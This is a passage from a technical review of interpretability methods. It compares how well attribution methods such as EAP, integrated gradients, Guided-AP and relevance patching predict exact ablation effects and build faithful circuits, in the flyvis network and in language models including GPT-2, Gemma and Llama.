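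Both planting studies used real language models, and the correct locations were known without relying on any attribution method. But the studies can't show whether ordinary training puts information in such places. The researchers chose the locations at random and kept them separate, while ordinary training may spread a memory over many layers or share it between texts. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing a few neurons in each of 47 layers erased more of a memorised text than zeroing the same number in almost any single layer. A method that finds isolated changes well could still be poor at finding a shared memory.

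### Intervening on every connection

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, worked with a network that had trained normally and measured the answer directly. The network, flyvis, models the fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring comes from a map of the fly's neurons, and training on video taught it to estimate motion. It has about 1.5 million connections, but all the connections from one cell type to another share a single strength, which leaves 604 connection classes. Dhawan intervened on each class separately, in ten trained copies of the network and for two responses to moving stripes. With M for the strength of the response,

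effect = (M_intact − M_intervened) / M_intact.

The intervention replaced the current through a connection class with zero, its average over videos of motion in other directions, or its value on the stimulus for the other response. The 20 most important classes were the same in all three runs of each measurement.

Dhawan then tested how well EAP and integrated gradients predict these effects, both when the score was built for the same intervention and when it was not. To match EAP to mean ablation, Dhawan estimated the effect of removing a connection's current and subtracted the estimated effect of putting the average current back. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of network and response. Spearman is the rank correlation over all 604 classes, and AUROC is the chance that one of the true top 20 ranks above one of the rest.

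| Method | Score built for | Tested against | Spearman | AUROC | True top 20 in the method's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Zero | Zero | 0.893 | 0.927 | 10.0 |
| EAP | Zero | Mean | 0.126 | 0.933 | 9.7 |
| EAP | Mean | Mean | 0.872 | 0.970 | 13.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.696 | 0.936 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Mean | 0.065 | 0.918 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Mean | Mean | 0.475 | 0.947 | 10.1 |

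A score built for zero-ablation is almost useless for predicting the order of mean-ablation effects. This can happen even when the metric is linear and a linear estimate of either ablation's effect is exact. Suppose the metric rises by 1 for each unit of current in either of two connections. One carries 10 units on the test video and 9 on average, and the other carries 2 on the test video and −2 on average. Zeroing them lowers the metric by 10 and 2, but replacing them with their averages lowers it by 1 and 4, which reverses their order.

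The AUROC hardly changes because it depends only on whether the top 20 rank above the other 584. It can also make a ranking look better than it is. An AUROC of 0.933 means that, on average, about 39 less important classes rank above each of the top 20. At 0.970, the number is still about 18, so even the best score in the table has only 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20.

When Dhawan restricted the comparison for EAP to the 100 most important classes, the correlation was still only 0.132 without matching, compared with 0.783 with it. Random ordering among negligible connections therefore doesn't explain the low Spearman values either. A mismatch is tolerable for drawing up a shortlist, but not for comparing the sizes of effects.

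EAP predicted the effects better than integrated gradients did, even though it uses a single gradient. This may be because Dhawan's version of integrated gradients changes all 604 strengths together along its path, so each score is a share of a joint effect, whereas the measured effects come from changing one class at a time. A gradient at the intact network is closer to changing one class alone, as Dhamdhere and colleagues argued about their image filters. The result doesn't show that averaging gradients is worse in general, since averaging along a path that changed only one connection would reproduce that connection's effect exactly.

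#### Do gradients overlook inhibition?

Many of the important connections in this network are inhibitory, meaning they suppress the cells they reach. Dhawan checked whether gradient methods miss these more often, counting a true top-20 entry as missed if a method ranked it outside its top 40. With scores matched to mean ablation, integrated gradients missed 127 of the 400 true top-20 entries, of which 44.1% were inhibitory, and EAP missed 72, of which 50.0% were inhibitory. The true top 20 were 43% to 46% inhibitory, so the methods don't seem to overlook inhibition in particular.

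#### From single effects to a circuit

Knowing the exact effect of each class on its own was not enough to find a working circuit. Dhawan kept the highest-ranked classes, zeroed the rest and counted how many were needed to preserve the network's response on at least six of eight video clips. Ranking by the measured single effects took a median of 320 of the 604 classes, the same as ranking by integrated gradients, while ranking by EAP took all 604. More accurate attribution than integrated gradients would therefore not have helped here.

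A different ablation made the circuits look misleadingly small. When Dhawan replaced each removed connection with its average current on the same video, searches that added one connection at a time succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The average still carried information about the video's direction of motion, so the replaced connections were supplying the answer. Mean ablation in a language model can have the same problem if the average comes from prompts that share the answer.

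Flyvis has no attention heads, softmax or layer normalisation, which cause many of the errors that Kramár et al. and Edin et al. found in transformers. EAP's accuracy on Flyvis therefore does not predict its accuracy on a language model. The need to match a score to its ablation should still apply to language models, because it follows from the definition of the effect.

Researchers can also measure the effect of every individual connection in a small language model, as Méloux and colleagues did by patching each one in GPT-2 small. But this kind of answer key doesn't cover the joint effects of multiple connections. Flyvis has about 182,000 pairs of connection classes, and GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of connections.

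The answer can also differ between copies of the same network. Dhawan searched 50 copies of flyvis, all with the same wiring and training task, for a small set of cell types that would preserve the tuning of the fly's motion-detecting cells, and found one in 25 of the copies. In 40 copies, silencing the output of those motion-detecting cells left the response intact on at most two of eight clips, but in two copies the response stayed intact on six. An answer established on one trained network may therefore be wrong for another with the same architecture.

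## Which methods work best on trained language models?

Nobody knows in advance which components of an ordinary language model perform a given task, so researchers judge localisation methods in two ways. They can check how closely a method's scores agree with activation patching, which measures each component's effect exactly. They can also build a circuit from the highest-scoring components or connections, ablate everything else and measure the circuit's faithfulness. The comparisons below exclude causal scrubbing because it scores a whole explanation and produces no ranking to test.

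A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, because activation patching changes one component at a time while a faithfulness test changes most of the network at once. Suppose we add a weak third component to toy B, so the metric becomes min(1, a + b) + 0.1c. As before, every activation is 1 on the clean input and 0 at the baseline. The table compares exact single-component effects with integrated gradients computed by moving all three components together.

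| Scores for a, b and c | Average error against activation patching | Top component | Faithfulness of a circuit with only that component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching: 0, 0, 0.1 | 0 | c | 9% |
| Integrated gradients: 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.33 | a or b | 91% |

The exact scores select the worse circuit because removing a or b alone has no effect.

### Accuracy for single heads

Zhang and Wang compared several methods with activation patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. The table gives each method's average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step correction divides the patch into five parts and applies the quadratic correction to each. GIM is the corrected gradient that Edin and colleagues developed.

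| Model and task | Attribution patching | Quadratic correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 24.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 | 25.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
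| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 75.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | 71.35 |

The five-step correction and ten-step integrated gradients are about equally accurate. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for each method, and tested both on nine combinations of model and task. The correction was significantly better on two of them, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B on IOI, but only by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points. The much larger gap for GPT-2 on Greater-Than was not significant.

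Zhang and Wang also report that on Pythia-410M with IOI, the five-step correction beat integrated gradients while using 3.5 times less compute. They compared it with integrated gradients at 35 steps, which gave an error of 18.47%, but ten steps had already given 17.26%. The extra steps didn't reduce the error, so the claimed saving is weak evidence about how the two methods compare.

GIM did worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations, partly because it is designed to leave out the attention self-repair that activation patching includes. Zhang and Wang accept that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits, not to score single components accurately.

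Whether GIM reduces error also depends on which attention heads are measured. In a separate test on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, GIM lowered the median error across heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But for the same model on factual completion, it raised the error on the top five heads, the ones researchers are most likely to report, from 68.65% to 75.07%.

Reducing the error does not always change the ranking. The quadratic correction cut the top-five error for GPT-2 on IOI by a third, but its Kendall correlation with the true ranking of all heads was 0.567, almost the same as the 0.568 for attribution patching. The gains came near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. On Greater-Than, the five-step correction found 83.2% of GPT-2's true top five heads, compared with 73.0% for integrated gradients and 70.1% for attribution patching.

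These methods can also estimate the effect of zero-ablation by using zero in place of the corrupted activation. For GPT-2 on IOI, attribution patching had a median error of 13.2% when predicting the effect of zeroing a head and 4.9% when predicting the effect of resampling it. For Pythia-410M, the errors were 9.4% for zeroing and 13.3% for resampling. The quadratic correction reduced the zero-ablation error to 2.2% for GPT-2 and 4.7% for Pythia-410M. Zeroing often moves an activation further from its usual values than resampling does, but its effect is not always harder to predict.

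### An unexplained error in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients has surprisingly high errors on factual completion. Scoring every head as zero would give an error of at most about 100% on this measure, so 63.91% is poor. Zhang and Wang move one head at a time, so the error should approach zero with enough steps. They say this and treat the method as an upper limit on accuracy, but they don't explain why its scores stay so far from the exact values.

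The error in integrated gradients probably doesn't come from using too few steps. On Pythia-410M with IOI, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 35 did not reduce the error. The five-step correction approximates the same integral in a different way, and its errors are within a percentage point of those for integrated gradients on most combinations. When two approximations agree this closely, they have probably converged. They may have converged to something other than the effect that activation patching measured, which would happen if they patched slightly different things than activation patching did.

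A related study suggests that integrated gradients themselves are not the problem. In their work on correcting attribution patching with exact measurements, Zhang and colleagues integrated along separate paths for 256 neurons per layer of Gemma-2-9B. Total errors with four integration points matched those with eight to three decimal places on all three tasks, so the integrals had converged by four points. The high errors in Zhang and Wang's comparison are therefore a reason to check that implementation before concluding that integrated gradients fail on factual recall.

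### Using a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues call their own method Guided-AP. It rests on the observation that the errors of many components on one prompt tend to have the same sign, so measuring a few components exactly can improve the estimates for the rest. For a layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons, the procedure is:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
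2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
3. Measure eight neurons from each group exactly, and take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Add that median to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron.
5. Spend another 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates, and use the exact values for all 256 measured neurons.

Using the median keeps a few very large errors from distorting the correction. If five estimates are too low by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, their total absolute error is 20. Adding the median, 2, to each estimate reduces the total to 12, while adding the mean, 4, reduces it only to 16.

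The sample also has to represent ordinary neurons. When the researchers calculated the shift from the 256 neurons with the largest estimated effects, the error on IOI was 93% higher than with no shift. Neurons with large effects have unusual errors, which are a poor guide to the errors for the thousands of neurons with small effects.

The next table compares Guided-AP with other methods on 30 prompts per task, giving the total error as a percentage of the total size of the true effects. The quadratic corrections and integrated gradients changed only 256 of attribution patching's estimates in each layer.

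| Method | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 1.3–2.6 |
| Quadratic correction | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% | 19 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.93% | 169–170 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.92% | 146–147 |
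| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 1.3–2.7 |
| Exact measurement of every neuron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53–125 |

Guided-AP had the lowest error of the approximate methods on every task. Its advantage over integrated gradients comes from correcting the estimates for the 14,080 unselected neurons, not from scoring the 256 selected ones more accurately. In the main experiments, which used more prompts, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 11% to 24%.

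These percentages make the practical benefit look larger than it is. Attribution patching was already within 2% on this measure, and both Guided-AP and exact measurement of the neurons with the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP mostly improves the estimates for the many neurons with small effects, so it adds little for someone who needs only a shortlist and is more useful for getting accurate values across a whole layer.

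The better choice depends on the task. Bringing the average error below 1% on IOI took 16.4 seconds per layer with exact measurement of the largest estimates and 2.1 seconds with Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, measuring only 32 neurons reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3 seconds. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target.

A second version of Guided-AP learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct average estimates over new prompts. This correction produced the large improvement on factual completion described earlier, but it raised the error on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. The researchers had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimates were large, and a head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on the rest. They estimate that, where the correction helps, it takes roughly 500 to 2,700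 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements used.

### From edge scores to circuits

Circuit studies usually score connections and judge the resulting circuit by its faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching of each connection on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes on the same scale as in the EAP-GP experiments, where 0% is the full model's performance on corrupted inputs and 100% is its performance on clean ones. They looked for circuits that kept 1–2% of the connections and at least 85% of the performance.

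EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, and more faithful on many tasks. Both methods selected many of the same components as the reference circuits, so measuring overlap alone would not have revealed this difference. Circuits from exact patching were only sometimes more faithful than both. Exact patching has no approximation error, so when its circuits were not more faithful, the cause must be that it scores each connection separately and then combines them.

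These results depend on the chosen circuit size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which combines scores over many sizes. If F(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion k of the connections, the benchmark's two measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ F(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(k)| dk.

CPR measures how well a method's circuits perform (higher is better), and CMD measures how far they are from reproducing the full model's behavior (lower is better). The two metrics can rank methods differently because a circuit can outperform the model. For example, a method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at half of the sizes and 0.5 at the others has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.5. Circuits that match the model at every size also have a CPR of 1, but their CMD is 0.

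Zhang and Wang used the benchmark to test EAP, EAP-IG and their five-step correction. For CPR they kept the connections with the highest signed scores, which leaves out those that work against the right answer. For CMD they kept the connections with the largest absolute scores.

| Model and task | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: five-step | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: five-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
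| GPT-2, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

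EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP in all six settings, but a lower CMD in only three. In Gemma-2-2B, EAP matched the model's behaviour more closely on every task. Whether averaging gradients helps therefore depends on whether the researcher wants a circuit that performs the task well or one that behaves like the model. Zhang and Wang report a single score per setting without error bars, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

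The five-step correction beat both alternatives on both measures in five of the six settings. For this test, Zhang and Wang scored each connection in isolation, so the method approximates exact patching of single connections. Choosing connections by accurate individual scores can produce a poor circuit, as in the modified toy B, but here it usually produced a better one. Redundancy in these models may be mild enough that removing approximation error matters more than accounting for redundancy.

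Gemma-2-2B on IOI is the exception. The five-step correction reduced the top-five error for heads from 16.53% to 6.58%, but it worsened CMD for circuits of connections from 0.045 to 0.054. The two tests score different kinds of component, so the correction may have been less accurate for connections. Still, the example shows that an improvement on one test can't be taken as evidence of an improvement on the other.

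### Relevance patching and individual neurons

Relevance patching (RelP) takes one backward pass, like attribution patching, but modifies the gradient. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied it to individual neurons. They developed the method at the same time as Jafari and colleagues, whose name for it they use. During the backward pass, they treat some quantities as constants:

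- **Normalisation.** The factor that rescales the residual stream stays fixed.
- **Activation functions.** The SiLU function in Llama models multiplies its input x by a sigmoid of x. The sigmoid stays fixed.
- **Attention.** The attention weights stay fixed, so the gradient passes only through the values that a head copies.

Where an MLP multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, they also halve the gradient, as Edin and colleagues do. These rules leave the model's output on the input unchanged. The score for a neuron v is its change in activation multiplied by the modified gradient:

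RelP score = (v_clean − v_corrupted) × modified ∂M/∂v.

Toy A shows why this can help. We can write min(1, 2a) as a × r, where r is the ratio of output to input. At the clean point r is 1, and holding it fixed gives the correct effect of 1 for zeroing a, whereas the ordinary gradient gave 0. But if the patch moves a from 1 to 0.5, the fixed ratio gives an effect of 0.5 when the true effect is 0. For a single function that outputs 0 at 0, holding the ratio fixed is exact when the baseline is 0, but it is not guaranteed to be exact for other baselines.

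Fixing the attention weights also has a drawback, because a component that matters only by changing where a later head attends receives no attribution through that head. This could be a serious omission on tasks such as IOI, where some heads influence the attention of others.

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced the others with their mean activations on 40 new pairs. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit to check that the behaviour disappeared. With RelP, about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests. Integrated gradients used ten times as many backward passes and needed more neurons for comparable results. RelP kept its advantage when the researchers used a baseline of zero instead of corrupted prompts, and when they evaluated the resulting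 circuits with zero-ablation instead of mean ablation.

This is good evidence that RelP selects useful sets of neurons, but it doesn't show that its scores for individual neurons are more accurate. The formula that Arora and colleagues give for integrated gradients changes one neuron at a time, so with enough steps it would reproduce exact patching. RelP may have done better because ten steps were too few, or because the exact effects of single neurons predict their joint effect poorly. Arora and colleagues' code also builds on that of Marks and colleagues, whose time-saving shortcut would turn the scores into shares of a joint effect. A comparison with exact patching of every neuron would help distinguish these explanations.

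The choice of neurons made a larger difference than the choice of attribution method. Earlier studies often scored the individual entries of an MLP layer's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead scored the neurons inside the layer, before the output matrix mixes them, and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this works because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the network more likely to use single neurons for distinct purposes. Nothing similar favors the individual entries of the output vector. With this change and RelP, neurons produced circuits about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features, so features may have had a large advantage in earlier work partly because of the neurons they were compared with.

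They also checked whether the selected neurons had the roles their activations suggested. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP identified 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. These results confirm that the neurons influence the answer, but they are weaker evidence about the scores as a whole because the researchers chose the neurons by hand.

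RelP's advantage largely disappears for bigger components. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on MIB with Llama 3.1, using connections between attention heads and MLP layers, and compared its CMD scores (lower is better) with the benchmark's published results.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science questions | Hard science questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
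| EAP, corrupted activations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, corrupted activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP, corrupted activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

RelP and ordinary EAP have the same average on the benchmark, and RelP is the sole winner only on the hard science questions. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best attribution method on the benchmark, which is a stronger claim than these results support. They also report the best of several RelP variants, which gives it a slight advantage. EAP-IG does no better than EAP here, which fits the CMD results for Gemma-2-2B.

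In this table, the choice of gradient matters less than two other choices. EAP, EAP-IG and RelP differ by only about 0.02. Scoring whole components instead of connections raises the average from 0.08 to 0.45, and using mean activations instead of corrupted ones raises it from 0.08 to 0.15.

### How much computation the methods need

Zhang and Wang judged integrated gradients too slow to calculate one head at a time on a model with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt, which adds up to about 25 GPU-days per task. The single-step quadratic correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on their larger models.

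| Method | Passes per prompt for 1,024 heads |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 backward |
| Quadratic correction, all heads together | 2 backward |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 5 backward |
| Activation patching | 1,024 forward |
| Quadratic correction, one head at a time | 2,048 backward |
| Integrated gradients, one head at a time, ten steps | 10,240 backward |

As in GPT-2 small, measuring these effects directly takes less computation. Activation patching needs a tenth as many passes, and Zhang and Wang had to run it anyway to get their reference values. In the neuron experiments with Gemma-2-9B, integrated gradients with eight points took about 147 seconds per layer to score 256 neurons, while exact patching of all 14,336 took between 53 and 125 seconds.

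The speed of the quadratic correction also needs qualification. By Zhang and Wang's own count, the five-step version requires as many passes per head as ten-step integrated gradients, yet they ran it on Llama-3.1-8B. They explain that the correction can handle all heads together. They calculate Hδ once, with δ containing the changes in every head, and read off the part that belongs to each one. For head i, that part gives

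δᵢᵀ(Hδ)ᵢ = δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

Only the first term belongs to head i alone. The sum contains head i's interactions with all the other heads, which single-head activation patching leaves out. In toy C, where the metric is a × b, the ordinary gradient correctly estimates that zeroing a lowers the metric by 1. Correcting a and b together changes this estimate to 0.5, which is a's share of the joint effect.

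These interactions can be large. In Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang and colleagues compared the combined size of a head's interaction terms with the head's own curvature. The median ratio rose from 5.8 with 32 heads to 77.2 with 1,152. The fast correction may still be useful, but it estimates something different from the slow one.

The five-step correction's reported speed and reported faithfulness come from different versions of the method. Zhang and Wang report that it scored GPT-2's 32,491 connections in 4.5 seconds for 100 examples, compared with 1.6 seconds for EAP and 4.9 for EAP-IG. That speed is possible only if they scored the connections together, whereas the correction's wins on MIB came from scoring each connection separately. For the fast methods, scoring is a small part of the work, since testing the resulting circuits at ten sizes took another 12 to 24 minutes.
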